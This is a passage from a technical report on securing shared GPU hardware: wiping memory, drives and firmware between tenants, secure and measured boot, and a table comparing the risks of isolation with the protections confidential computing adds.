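### Cleaning hardware between tenants

Dedicated hardware has usually had a previous tenant. NVIDIA tells operators to wipe memory, erase local drives and return the firmware on every device to a known good state before the next tenant arrives. Firmware needs a separate reset because malicious firmware can survive erasing the drives and reinstalling the operating system.

Confidential mode makes part of this automatic. NVIDIA says that once a secure session ends, the GPU will not start another until a reset has wiped it, so an operator can't skip the reset by mistake, as could happen with a manual procedure. The reset covers the GPU but not the server's drives or other devices.

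NVIDIA recommends two methods for checking the firmware. Secure boot loads only software that a trusted company has signed. Measured boot records a fingerprint of everything that loads, which can expose tampering even if someone has stolen a signing key. The operator should apply both to every processor that runs an operating system, including those that manage the server and its network connections.

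Customers who hold the hardware have to clear their own data from it. Before returning an air-gapped appliance to Google for maintenance, the DoD must remove its drives and key devices, then protect the drives until it has sanitized or destroyed them. In a commercial cloud, a tenant may be able to check the firmware through attestation but usually has to trust the provider's statement that it wiped the memory. LeftoverLocals showed that some GPUs did not clear their memory as users might have expected, so a cautious tenant can ask for the results of memory-clearing tests on the same type of GPU.

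### Risks and protections compared

The last column covers the evidence that the protection works, which can be thin even where the risk itself is well established.

| Risk | Separation that helps most | What confidential computing adds | Evidence for the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing leaks inside one GPU | A whole GPU | The same protection, because it requires a whole GPU | Strong, since the tenants no longer share the chip |
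| Timing leaks between GPUs in one server | A whole server | Probably little, since encryption does not hide delays | Thin for confidential computing |
| Bit flips caused by a neighbor | A whole GPU, or a whole server if the neighbor could take over the host | A barrier between the host and the tenant's data | Thin for confidential computing |
| Data left by a previous tenant | Wiping memory, drives and firmware | An automatic wipe of the GPU | Thin, because tenants rarely see test results |
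| A neighbor taking over the host | A whole server | Hides data from the host, but the host can still stop the work | Moderate; independent testing covered one H100 system |
| A hacked control plane or stolen keys | A separate control plane, or an air gap | Protects data in use if the tenant's own keys stay safe | Thin on how much separation reduces break-ins |
| A dishonest administrator | Hardware in the tenant's own custody | Blocks most remote reading, but not physical attacks | Moderate |
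| Tampering with a server's memory | A guarded site and trusted suppliers | Little, if the attacker also controls the host | Strong that encryption fails; thin on how well sites detect altered parts |
| A poisoned model | None | None | Strong that separation alone does not help |
| Loss of service | Reserved hardware and a second site | None | Thin, with few public figures |
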